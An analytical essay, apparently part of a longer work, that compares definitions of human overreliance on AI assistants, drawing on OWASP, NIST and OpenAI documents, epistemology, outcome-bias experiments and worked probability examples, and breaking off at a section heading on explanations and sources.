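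This definition suits assistants. An observer can apply it to a single decision before anyone knows how the decision turned out. It doesn't require an answer key, so it works for a eulogy, where we can ask whether the dead man's daughter read it through before the funeral and checked that its stories were about him. It also covers false reassurance, since the man with chest pain had no adequate grounds for cancelling his appointment.

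### What OpenAI, OWASP and NIST wrote

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the GPT-4 model in 2023, says that overreliance "occurs when users excessively trust and depend on the model". It says this "potentially" leads to unnoticed mistakes and inadequate oversight, so a user can over-rely without any mistake occurring. OpenAI lists three ways it can happen: users may stop watching for errors because they trust the model, fail to oversee it as the situation requires, or use it in fields where they lack the expertise to spot mistakes.

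Lack of expertise is an awkward case because it is one of the best reasons to ask for advice but also makes the advice harder to check. Under the expected-correctness definition, the less a person knows, the more she should rely on a good adviser. Someone who can't read her own blood test may get a better interpretation from an assistant than she could produce herself, yet be unable to tell whether it is right. Under the capability form, whether she is overrelying depends on how well the assistant reads blood tests, while the checking form suggests that she show the result to a doctor before acting on it.

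OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has changed its wording on overreliance several times. The first version of its list of the ten main risks for language model applications, published in 2023, included an entry on overreliance, *LLM09*. It described people or systems depending on language models "without sufficient oversight" and did not require the output to be wrong. In the revised entry, the danger arises when a model produces erroneous information in an authoritative manner and people or systems trust it without oversight or confirmation, so the output must be wrong as well as unchecked.

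The 2025 edition replaced the entry with OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, which treats overreliance as a "related issue" that occurs when users place too much trust in generated content and fail to verify its accuracy. This definition doesn't require the content to be wrong, although the rest of the entry is about false and misleading content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition defines misinformation as output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading but credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an AI agent's action. Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, describes the change of name as a shift in focus from user behaviour to the output.

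OWASP had practical reasons for the move. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security firm, calls the earlier emphasis on over-trusting users too narrow, because model outputs now trigger actions in other software without anyone reading them first. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, argues for assuming that AI will sometimes fail and putting enforceable controls around it. A security team can limit what a program can do more easily than it can change how carefully people read. The shift doesn't, however, help anyone decide whether a particular reader was careful enough.

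The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its guidance on the risks of generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, in July 2024. It lists overreliance under the risk "human-AI configuration", together with automation bias, emotional entanglement, treating the system too much like a person, and aversion to algorithms. The definition of that risk doesn't explain what overreliance is, so it is compatible with every definition discussed so far. The reference page *NIST AI 600-1*, which covers publications up to March 2026, reports no change to the guidance since its release.

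OpenAI's later documents emphasized a different kind of reliance. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has a section on "Anthropomorphization and emotional reliance", and the news report *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024) quotes OpenAI's observation that some early testers used language that might indicate they were forming connections with the model. A person can become attached to an assistant without accepting any of its factual claims, so the earlier wording doesn't cover such cases.

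The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the plainest definition based on checking. It describes overreliance as treating a model's output as trusted and correct "without appropriate checks", and mentions poor decisions and security mistakes only as possible consequences. As with "sufficient oversight" and "adequate verification", the reader has to decide how much checking is enough.

### Warranted trust

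Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give this definition some philosophical support. They treat trust as directed at a "contract", meaning something specific that a person expects of a model, such as accurate predictions. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, and a person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If changing the model's ability to keep the contract could not change the person's trust, that trust is unwarranted, even if the model is trustworthy.

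Suppose two shopkeepers ask the same assistant about tax deadlines, and it answers these questions very well. One trusts it because she has checked its answers against the official calendar every month for two years, and the other trusts it because it writes clearly. If the company replaced the model with a less accurate one that wrote equally well, the first shopkeeper would notice at her next check, while the second would keep trusting it. Both have met every deadline so far, but only the first shopkeeper's trust is warranted.

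This helps explain why fluent writing worries people who study overreliance. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's mistakes could be more convincing than those of earlier models because of its authoritative tone, or because it surrounded them with accurate, detailed information. Some of OpenAI's early studies also suggested that GPT-4's hedging might lead users to trust it for seeming careful, although it didn't always admit its limits accurately. Users who trust a model because of its tone, whether confident or cautious, could keep trusting it even if it became less accurate.

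Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when a person can follow the model's reasoning and it agrees with what she regards as good reasoning. It is extrinsic when it comes from the model's observed behaviour, for instance through tests or the judgement of experts who have used it. Both apply to assistants. A gardener might accept an assistant's pruning advice because the explanation fits what she knows about how roses grow, or because its last thirty pieces of advice worked.

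Jacovi and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to a single accepted answer. It classifies trust as warranted or unwarranted, but the hurried clerk with forty letters to send may hardly trust the assistant. The definition then doesn't cover his case, even though he has relied on the drafts without adequate grounds.

The contract is also harder to specify for an assistant than for a model that does one job. The tenant might trust the assistant to answer legal questions, answer questions about notice periods, or state what her own lease says. An assistant that has never seen the lease could be trustworthy for the first two but not the third.

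The test may be too easy to pass, because almost anyone would stop trusting an assistant that began to answer in gibberish. Someone who would still trust the assistant if its accuracy fell from 95% to 60%, but not if it fell to 5%, does respond to trustworthiness, though far too weakly. Warrant therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and a definition of overreliance needs to specify how much is enough.

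### Answers that are right by accident

Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, offers an older argument for not judging by the outcome alone. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Bertrand Russell describes someone who looks at a stopped clock, thinking it is running, at a moment when the time it shows is correct. His belief about the time is true, but Russell says it isn't knowledge. If he had looked five minutes later, he would have believed the clock just the same and been wrong.

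Similarly, the tenant's belief that she has to give two months' notice is true, but nothing she did connects it with her lease. If knowing something requires more than being right about it, accepting an answer well may also require more than the answer being correct. That supports treating the tenant and her neighbour alike.

The comparison is imperfect, however. Russell's man lacks knowledge because he was unlucky with his clock, and it would be harsh to call him careless, since most clocks work and most people trust them without checking the time elsewhere. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) made this gap between justification and knowledge famous. In one of its cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself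 will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and justified, but most philosophers agree with Gettier that he didn't know it.

An assistant's user can be in Smith's position. Suppose an archivist asks when a bridge opened and the assistant invents the date 1887. She checks the standard local history, which also gives 1887. The book's author misread a document, but the bridge did open in 1887. The archivist's belief is true by accident, so on Gettier's view she doesn't know it, but she consulted the source any competent colleague would have used. It would be strange to say she over-relied on the assistant.

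The definition therefore can't require knowledge. It needs only the weaker condition that a person have good enough reasons, although in Gettier's cases, someone with such reasons is right only by luck. The epistemological argument shows that being right isn't enough, and we have to look at the person's reasons to work out what else is needed.

Accepting an output is also different from believing it. A programmer may accept generated code into a test version to find out whether it works. She may have excellent grounds for trying the code even though she has poor grounds for believing that it works. The arguments from Russell and Gettier also concern statements that are true or false, but much of what people accept from assistants is neither, such as a plan, a tone or a turn of phrase.

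### Overreliance in a database of incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues applied the checking form to 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. The entries cover 2015 to 2025 and AI systems of all kinds. Three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) classified each entry as involving overreliance or not, based on its title and description. The researchers counted only the 147 entries (11%) that all three models classified as overreliance. The yearly number rose as AI came into wider use, while overreliance made up what they call a sustained share of incidents.

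One author then classified 100 of the entries by hand, without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with the models on 78. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.528. Ibrahim and colleagues call this agreement moderate and think it is good enough for describing trends, but say stronger claims would need more human raters and a larger sample.

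The reported figures don't quite fit together. The researchers say that half of the 100 entries were ones the models had labelled as overreliance, which would make the models' rate 50%, but they report 37% for both the models and the author. If the 37% is correct, the author agreed with 26 of the models' 37 positive labels and found 11 more cases among the other 63 entries. If those proportions held for the whole database, only about 103 of the models' 147 positive labels would be right, and the models would have missed about 208 cases. Overreliance would then account for roughly 23% of the entries, about twice the models' share. This is a rough estimate based on one person's reading, but it shows how much the total depends on what a judge counts as overreliance.

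A larger problem is that the database collects cases where something went wrong. The tenant's letter would never appear in it, and her neighbour's might if he had complained. The study therefore tested the definition almost entirely on bad outcomes, although the definition is meant to apply whatever the outcome. We can't use the study to estimate how often people accept outputs without adequate checks, or what share of those acceptances end in harm, because nobody reported the ones that ended well.

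The instructions to the models also reintroduced outcomes. Two of the prompt's seven descriptions of overreliance mention them outright: a lack of supervision that led to harm when the AI made errors, and users who failed to question outputs that turned out to be wrong. The other five, such as following recommendations blindly, don't require an error. But a judge who already knows that a chatbot's advice put someone in hospital can easily conclude that the person should have checked it, and a short incident description may not mention whether they did.

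The incident records behind OWASP's 2026 list have the same limitation. According to Respan, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Misinformation ranked near the top in the incident record but near the bottom in a vote among practitioners. This suggests that practitioners underestimate how often false output does damage, but it doesn't show how often people accept outputs without good reason. To measure that, researchers would need a sample of ordinary use with some record of what people checked, such as which sources they clicked on.

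### How much checking is adequate

Critics can fairly complain that this definition depends mostly on what counts as "adequate". A lawyer and a student may both accept a summary of a court case after reading it once, and we would probably judge them differently.

Liao's formula for the expected value of relying can supply a threshold for some tasks. With a reward $R$ for a right answer and a loss $L$ from a wrong one, accepting the answer is better than doing without it when the probability $p$ that it is right, given everything the user has to go on, satisfies

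$$p > \frac{L}{R+L}$$

Suppose a caterer asks an assistant to convert a recipe for 80 guests from cups to grams. A right answer saves her €10 worth of time, and a wrong one wastes €190 worth of ingredients. She should accept the answer only if she can be more than 95% sure of it, since 190/(190 + 10) = 0.95. If the assistant gets 90% of such conversions right and she has nothing else to go on, she doesn't have good enough grounds to accept its answer, even when the answer is right.

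The same calculation can be used to compare checks. OWASP recommends both comparing several responses from a model and comparing its output with trusted external sources. I assume that neither check makes the caterer reject a right answer. If she asks again and the assistant repeats eight of every ten mistakes, then out of 100 conversions, 90 right ones and 8 wrong ones pass. She can be about 92% sure of an answer that passed, so she has checked it but still lacks adequate grounds for accepting it. If she uses a printed conversion table that exposes nine out of ten mistakes, only one wrong answer passes along with the 90 right ones, and she can be about 99% sure, which is enough.

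No one can fill in these numbers for a eulogy or a career decision. Professions often deal with this by setting a standard in advance. A law firm might require someone to look up every case a generated brief cites, and a researcher could then count any brief filed without that step as overreliance. Another firm might set a different rule. The main safeguard is to set the standard before knowing whether the output was right, because people who know an answer was wrong tend to think it obviously needed more checking.

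### A good record as grounds

A long record of good answers may itself be adequate grounds. Suppose a bookkeeper has an assistant sort receipts into tax categories and checks every one for the first few months. If she finds no mistakes in $n$ receipts, she can be 95% confident that its error rate is below the value of $e$ that satisfies

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05$$

After 20 receipts, $e$ is about 14%, so she has learned little. After 2,000 it is about 0.15%, and she could reasonably stop checking ordinary receipts. If a definition still classed this as overreliance, she could avoid overrelying only by ignoring good evidence.

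A track record is good grounds for accepting new answers only if the earlier answers were checked and found correct. Someone who has accepted the assistant's categories for 2,000 receipts without checking them, and hasn't heard from the tax office, knows only that nobody has complained yet. The new receipts must also resemble the old ones, since a foreign invoice may be harder to classify than a train ticket. The record may also stop applying if the company behind the assistant replaces the model, which the user may not notice.

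If records count as grounds, this definition comes close to the expected-correctness definition. Under either definition, the person who is right 60% of the time doesn't over-rely when she follows a nearly perfect AI, provided she knows its record. The caterer's threshold also comes from an expected-value calculation, much like a rational decision-maker's.

The remaining difference concerns why the person accepted the output. Epistemologists distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief because of those reasons. Suppose two bookkeepers have both seen the record of 2,000 correct receipts. One relies on the assistant because of that record. The other has forgotten it and relies on the assistant because its answers sound confident. Their information justifies the same amount of reliance, and they rely equally often, so the expected-correctness definition classifies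 them the same way. Under the unwarranted-acceptance definition, only the second over-relies. She would probably also be slower to react if the assistant started making confident mistakes.

The distinction makes the definition harder to apply, because a researcher has to find out why each bookkeeper accepts the assistant's categories, not just how often, and people don't always know their own reasons. The expected-correctness definition may be enough for a company deciding whether to add a warning, but the difference between the two colleagues matters a great deal to someone training new bookkeepers.

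### Right answers that nobody checked

The tenant's letter harmed no one, and reading the lease first would have taken her only a few minutes. A reader might reasonably ask why this counts as overreliance.

Plato considered a version of this question in the *Meno*. Socrates remarks that a man who has a correct opinion about the road to Larissa, but has never travelled it, will guide others there as well as a man who knows the way. He adds that true opinions are valuable while they stay, but tend to run away unless a person ties them down by working out why they are true. If the tenant's brother told her that the notice period was one month, she would have no reason to prefer the assistant's answer to his. If she had read the lease, she could have shown him the clause.

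William Clifford took a sterner view in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner doubts that his old ship is seaworthy, but he talks himself out of his doubts without having it inspected and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks. Clifford argues that the owner would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely, because the evidence he had gave him no right to believe in the ship. Luck also decides the outcome in the tenant's case, but the shipowner suppressed his doubts and risked other people's lives, whereas the tenant had no doubts and risked a month's rent. We can therefore accept Clifford's verdict on the shipowner without blaming the tenant, and the definition can classify her acceptance as unwarranted without treating it as a serious fault.

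A more practical reply is that this kind of acceptance recurs. If she treats every answer as she treated this one, some will be wrong, and her approach gives her no way to tell which. Right answers may also do harm over time. OpenAI warns that people who come to depend on a model may fail to learn new skills or lose ones they have. Ibrahim and colleagues call this separate problem overdependence, a pattern of letting the system replace one's own thinking. They define overreliance as a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and note that either can occur without the other. By their definitions, a possible loss of skill is not a reason to call her acceptance of one letter overreliance.

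Sometimes the missing check matters in the individual case, because other people are relying on it. If a pharmacist signs a form saying she checked a dosage the assistant generated, but she didn't, the patient may come to no harm. But the doctor who reads the form will believe that two people have looked at the dose, when no one has.

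## The same acts under each definition: uncertainty and luck

Applying all five definitions to the same few acts shows where they disagree:

- A student needs an article to support a claim in her essay. She knows that her assistant invents about four in ten of the citations it gives, but she pastes one in without looking it up. The article is real and supports her claim.
- Another student does exactly the same, but her article does not exist.
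- An accountant checks a generated figure against the official register and accepts it. The figure is wrong, and the register contains the same mistake.
- A tourist in Helsinki who reads no Finnish asks an assistant to translate a notice on a museum door. She knows that it gets 99% of such notices right. She could send a photograph to her hotel and wait five minutes for a reply, but she doesn't. The assistant says that the museum opens at one o'clock today. She comes back at one and gets in.
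- Another tourist does the same at another museum, but the notice says that it closes at one. She comes back at one and misses her visit.

The students want a real source, the accountant wants a correct figure, and the tourists want to see the museum. None of them had an answer of their own before asking.

| | Wrong-output | Missed-goal | RAIR and RSR | Expected-correctness | Unwarranted-acceptance |
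|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky student (unchecked, poor record, right) | Appropriate | Appropriate | No verdict | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Unlucky student (unchecked, poor record, wrong) | Overreliance | Overreliance | No verdict | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Accountant (checked, wrong) | Overreliance | Overreliance | No verdict | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Lucky tourist (unchecked, excellent record, right) | Appropriate | Appropriate | No verdict | Appropriate | Overreliance if she had to check |
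| Unlucky tourist (unchecked, excellent record, wrong) | Overreliance | Overreliance | No verdict | Appropriate | Overreliance if she had to check |

The unlucky student over-relied under every definition that settles the question. Her situation resembles that of the lawyers who filed a brief citing six invented cases, perhaps the most familiar kind of overreliance on an assistant. Because these definitions classify such situations the same way, a writer can switch definitions without noticing.

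### No first answer, no verdict

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) give no verdict on any of the five acts because both rates require a first answer.

A researcher might try to fill the gap by treating "no answer" as a wrong answer. The lucky student and the lucky tourist would then show correct AI reliance, since each went from a wrong answer to a right one. The other three would remain unscored, because their first answer and the assistant's would both be wrong. Nobody without an answer could over-rely, even a student who pasted in invented citations, because overreliance under this approach means giving up a right answer for a wrong one.

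Guo and colleagues' reliance level has a similar limitation. They assume that the person can make her own prediction about each case, and they find it hard to conceive of reliance when she can't. The verdicts in the expected-correctness column therefore use the broader definition instead of this measure.

### The lucky student and the accountant

If a definition takes the outcome into account, the accountant over-relied and the lucky student did not. If it ignores the outcome, the verdicts are reversed.

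Results-based definitions judge the accountant's reliance to be worse than the student's because the accountant's client received a wrong figure, while the student's reader received a real source. That seems perverse, since the accountant looked up the figure and the student knowingly took a 40% risk of citing an invented article. Still, a company that wants fewer errors to reach its clients has more to learn from the accountant's case, and should correct the register. The results-based verdicts are a useful record of which errors got through, but misleading as a judgement of the two people.

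The expected-correctness verdict on the student also depends on how much an invented citation costs her. She has no citation of her own and the assistant's are real 60% of the time, so on accuracy alone she should accept it under Fok and Weld's standard. Suppose, however, that a real citation earns her one mark, an invented one loses her five, and an unsupported claim earns nothing. Pasting in the citation then has an expected value of

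$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$$

Both students would have done better on average by leaving the citation out. Including it gained one student a mark and lost the other five, and that six-mark difference is entirely due to luck.

The calculation also shows how serious the overreliance was. If 80% of the assistant's citations were real, the expected loss would be only 0.2 marks, and above about 83% there would be an expected gain. Guo and colleagues object that grading people only by whether they accepted right or wrong advice hides such differences. They think overreliance is a bigger concern when the AI and the person differ greatly in how likely they are to be right than when they are about equally likely.

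### The tourists and the demand for checking

Two definitions that ignore the outcome lead to different conclusions about the tourists. Under the expected-correctness definition, neither tourist over-relied, because an assistant that is right 99% of the time is a far better guide to a Finnish notice than someone who reads no Finnish. Under the definition that requires adequate grounds, both over-relied if those grounds must include a check.

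Raees and Papangelis take the stricter view. They argue that users who accept everything from a highly accurate system may perform well but are merely complying with it rather than relying on it appropriately. Fok and Weld are also uneasy about such cases. They ask whether an AI that far outperforms people should simply operate on its own, and they consider it arguably naive to think that someone who trusts it blindly provides meaningful oversight.

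These objections are strongest when overseeing the system is the person's job. If the museum hired a translator to check the assistant's signs and she approved them all without reading them, she would add nothing, however good the assistant was. The tourist has no such duty and only wants to know when she can get in.

Whether she should check also depends on how long checking takes. Suppose she would give up two hours of her day to avoid missing the museum, and that asking the hotel takes five minutes and she would learn of any mistake from the reply. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, asking saves her an average of 1% of 120 minutes, or 1.2 minutes, which is less than the five it takes, so she does better not to ask. If the assistant were right only 90% of the time, asking would save her 12 minutes on average, so she should ask. The two options are equally good at an accuracy of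 about 96%.

People seem to weigh benefits and drawbacks in a similar way. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people are less likely to over-rely when being right matters a lot (such as avoiding an unprofessional email to a boss) than when it matters little (such as judging the sentiment of a tweet).

Some answers are also much harder to check than others. Fok and Weld describe an AI that tells a person whether there is a way through a maze. If it only says yes, she can't verify the answer without solving the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. But if it does, she knows only that this path is wrong, and there may still be another way through. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the AI gives. If people had a general duty to check answers, they would therefore often have to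 redo the whole task.

Most of the disagreement disappears if a known record counts as adequate grounds, as it did for the bookkeeper with her 2,000 checked receipts. In that case, a tourist who relies on the assistant because of its record has not over-relied under either definition.

### Three definitions in one paper

Ibrahim and colleagues use one definition of overreliance in their introduction, another in their incident count and a third in their proposed measures. The columns below follow that order. The three definitions conflict on four of the five acts. The table assumes that the accountant's assistant is generally good at producing such figures.

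| Did this person over-rely? | Beyond warranted capabilities | Without adequate verification | Relied and missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky student | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlucky student | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountant | No | No | Yes |
| Lucky tourist | No | Yes | No |
| Unlucky tourist | No | Yes | Yes |

All three definitions agree only about the unlucky student. If the introduction's mention of incorrect outputs meant that accepting any incorrect output is overreliance, the first column would change, because the accountant and the unlucky tourist would also have over-relied.

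An example elsewhere in the paper adds a condition. Programmers over-rely when they accept insecure code, deferring to the model "even if they have the information or expertise to act differently". If overreliance requires that the user could have known better, the tourists are excused because neither reads Finnish, but the students are not, since either could have searched for the article.

Ibrahim and colleagues believe that definitions across disciplines converge on three points: overreliance is typically unintentional, it arises from misaligned trust or expectations, and it produces measurable failures in judgement or oversight. The unlucky student fits only the last. She knew how often the assistant invents citations, so her expectations were accurate, and she skipped the check on purpose. If overreliance required misaligned expectations, even her act, the clearest of the five, would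 not qualify.

Using several definitions is partly defensible, since the paper covers tasks as different as finding facts and getting relationship advice. But it makes the paper's results hard to combine, because the incident count is based on inadequate verification and the proposed measures are based on missed goals. In a database of things that went wrong, these two definitions give different results mainly for people like the accountant, who checked and were still misled. In ordinary use, where most answers are right, they would also give different results for everyone who accepted a right answer without checking it.

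### Outcome bias

People tend to judge a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in five experiments, reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988).

In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher after a success.

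Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher average ratings to the successes.

A possible explanation is that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. In the second experiment, 41 students also rated the importance of various arguments. They gave the arguments for surgery more weight when the result was good and a physician had made the decision, but not when the patient had made it, so the shift in attention explains at most part of the effect.

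The students might also have suspected that the physicians knew more than the descriptions revealed, so Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel in the third experiment. One man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated this choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he took the certain $200. The students rated that choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

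In the fourth experiment, the bias also appeared in predictions about a physician's future competence. Participants knew that the physician only made the decision and that someone else carried out the procedure. Baron and Hershey excluded the competence ratings of participants who thought the outcome should affect those ratings, but the remaining ratings were still slightly higher after a success.

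In the last experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, and nobody knew the mix in the "mystery" deck. Some participants read that the classmate chose the mystery deck first and then the ordinary one. When both draws won, 13 of these participants became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the classmate had a better reason to switch after losing the first draw, since a black card suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red ones.

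A much larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), found the same bias. Each of the 692 online participants saw only one version of the bypass case. Ratings after a success and after a failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original experiment. The original students had rated both versions, and some had repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect smaller. In the replication, the bias also appeared among people who said that outcomes should not count.

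These participants rated physicians, patients and gamblers, not users of assistants. But a reviewer who knows that a student's citation was invented is in much the same position when deciding whether the student checked enough. The reviewer will probably judge the unlucky student more harshly than the lucky one, although both did the same thing. Baron and Hershey suggest reconsidering a bad result from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. A reviewer could also judge the checking before learning whether the output was right.

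Outcome bias doesn't show that results-based definitions are mistaken. Baron and Hershey's participants were rating the quality of someone's thinking, whereas a researcher who counts accepted errors need not make any claim about thinking. She makes a mistake if she concludes from the count alone that the users were careless. Baron and Hershey also accept some uses of outcomes. For example, they accept that it makes sense to punish people more severely for worse consequences, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were.

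### Results as evidence about process

Defenders of outcome grading can reply that results are evidence about process, especially over many cases. Baron and Hershey partly agree. They accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that people can learn probabilities from the results of a series of similar decisions. But if the judge already has all the relevant information, a single result adds no evidence about the quality of the decision.

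Researchers later disputed the strength of this evidence. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research on judging by outcomes for failing to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because carelessness leads to bad results, a bad result must come from carelessness. He added that researchers can study judgement by outcomes whether or not it is a bias.

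The inference from result to process is stronger when careless users are common. Suppose an assistant is wrong on ten questions in every hundred. Careless users accept all ten wrong answers, careful users catch nine of them, and both groups accept every right answer. If half of all users are careless, someone who accepted a wrong answer is careless with a probability of 10/11, or 91%. If only one user in twenty is careless, the probability is 34%, because the many careful users together accept more wrong answers than the few careless ones. Accepting a right answer doesn't change the probability that a user is careless in either case, since both groups accept all of them.

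In this example, averaging over a thousand questions makes the two groups easy to tell apart, as its defenders claim. A careless user accepts about 100 wrong answers and a careful one about ten.

Averaging over many cases does not work for the tourist. Suppose she uses the same assistant for a thousand notices and accepts every translation. About ten will be wrong and she will accept all ten, so her overreliance is 100% under the wrong-output definition. It would still be 100% after a million notices, although she is following the best policy available to her. Averaging her gains and losses over all the notices would show that the policy is a good one, but averaging only over the wrong translations cannot, because it leaves out the 990 or so correct ones that justified her reliance.

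### Too few wrong outputs to score

Averaging also requires enough wrong outputs, and a good assistant may not produce them. If it is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that 50 questions contain no wrong output is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

About 60% of the time, then, a user gets no wrong outputs, so the share of wrong outputs she accepted is undefined. Another 31% of the time she gets exactly one, so the share can only be 0% or 100%.

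| Assistant's accuracy | Chance of no wrong output in 50 questions | Questions needed for an average of ten wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 100 |
| 95% | 8% | 200 |
| 99% | 61% | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 10,000 |

Relative self-reliance (RSR) has even fewer cases to score, because it also requires the user's first answer to be right. If she answers 60% of questions correctly by herself and her mistakes are independent of the assistant's, about 74% of 50-question sets will contain no such cases.

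Pooling data across users helps only with estimating averages. A thousand users answering 50 questions each would see about 500 wrong outputs, enough for a good estimate of how often the group accepts them, but about 600 users would see none. If the group accepted half of the wrong outputs, it would also be hard to tell whether every user accepts about half or half the users accept everything.

The problem gets worse as assistants improve. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that more capable systems make fewer errors, but that those errors are harder to detect because the outputs are more convincing. They conclude that measuring overreliance becomes more important as AI advances. But as errors become rarer, there are fewer of them to count in a measure based on accepted errors.

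### How planted errors change what users should expect

Researchers can plant errors, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. Suppose an experimenter gives the tourist 50 notices to translate with the assistant that is right 99% of the time, and replaces ten of its translations with wrong ones. This gives the experimenter at least ten wrong outputs to score, but it lowers the assistant's accuracy in the experiment to about 79%.

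This reverses the expected-correctness verdict. At an accuracy of 99%, asking the hotel takes five minutes and saves the tourist an average of 1.2, so she should accept the translation unchecked. At 79%, asking saves her about 25 minutes on average, so she should ask. Because the experimenter has made checking worthwhile, they can't conclude from the experiment that people should check more in ordinary use, where it isn't.

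The participant's knowledge also matters, and an experimenter who plants errors has no good accuracy figure to give her. If he says 99%, he misleads her, and she is justified in accepting the planted errors given what she was told. If he says 79%, he puts her on guard, and she may behave differently than she does at home. If he says nothing, he doesn't know what accuracy she expected.

She may also work it out for herself. Suppose she notices two mistakes in the first ten translations. An assistant that is right 99% of the time would make two or more mistakes in only about one in every 230 sets of ten, so she has good reason to lower her expectations and start checking. Her low overreliance in the rest of the experiment would then be a response to the planted errors, and might not carry over to an assistant that rarely gives her reason to doubt it.

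Selecting cases can have a similar effect even when nobody plants an error. Schemmer and colleagues chose hotel reviews so that their model was right on only half of them. Its usual accuracy was therefore no longer a guide to its accuracy on the reviews that participants saw.

Planting fewer errors reduces the distortion. With one planted error in 50 notices, the tourist's assistant is still right about 97% of the time. Asking the hotel would save her 3.6 minutes on average, less than the five minutes it takes, so accepting the translations unchecked remains reasonable. If 200 participants each saw one planted error and 60% accepted it, the experimenter could estimate the rate for people like them at roughly 53% to 67%. He would still know almost nothing about any one participant, since most would have only that error to score. To find out whether a particular person checks, he would also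 have to record what she does when the assistant is right.

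## Observing how people rely on assistants: what experiments record of process and outcome

Researchers who run experiments with language model assistants record whether participants accept right and wrong answers, and a growing number also record details such as whether participants opened a source, how long they took, or where they say they found their answer. What researchers record limits which definitions of overreliance they can apply. For the wrong-output definition, they only need to record agreement with wrong answers, but for the unwarranted-acceptance definition they need some evidence of the participant's grounds for accepting an answer. To calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), they need the participant's answer from before seeing the assistant's, which researchers studying assistants often don't collect.

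### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, tested whether people rely less on an AI that admits uncertainty. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and randomly assigned them to four groups:

- one group saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with no hedging;
- one saw the same answers, half of them with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems";
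- one saw the same answers, half of them with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems";
- one answered without the AI.

The AI search engine was right on half the questions, and participants could also use any other resources. For outcomes, the researchers recorded whether participants agreed with the AI and whether their final answers were right. For process, they recorded how long participants took, whether they clicked on the AI's sources, and which resources they said they had used. The researchers did not ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's, because they had chosen questions that they didn't expect people to be able to answer alone.

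First-person hedges made participants agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because participants accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

Accuracy rose even though the researchers attached hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges gave no clue to which answers were wrong. If the hedges had only made participants more suspicious, participants would have rejected about as many extra right answers as wrong ones, and their accuracy would have stayed the same. The hedges may instead have led some participants to look for the answer elsewhere. The click records might not show this, since a later paper by Kim and others reports that people in a study of hedged AI search, apparently this one, rarely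 clicked on the source links, and participants may have used other websites.

The study best supports the wrong-output definition. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who agrees with the AI might have given the same answer without it, but random assignment makes such cases about equally common in every group. The group without AI shows how often people reach a wrong answer by themselves, so a researcher can estimate how many extra errors the AI caused, though not which participants it misled.

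### Explanations, sources and contradictions

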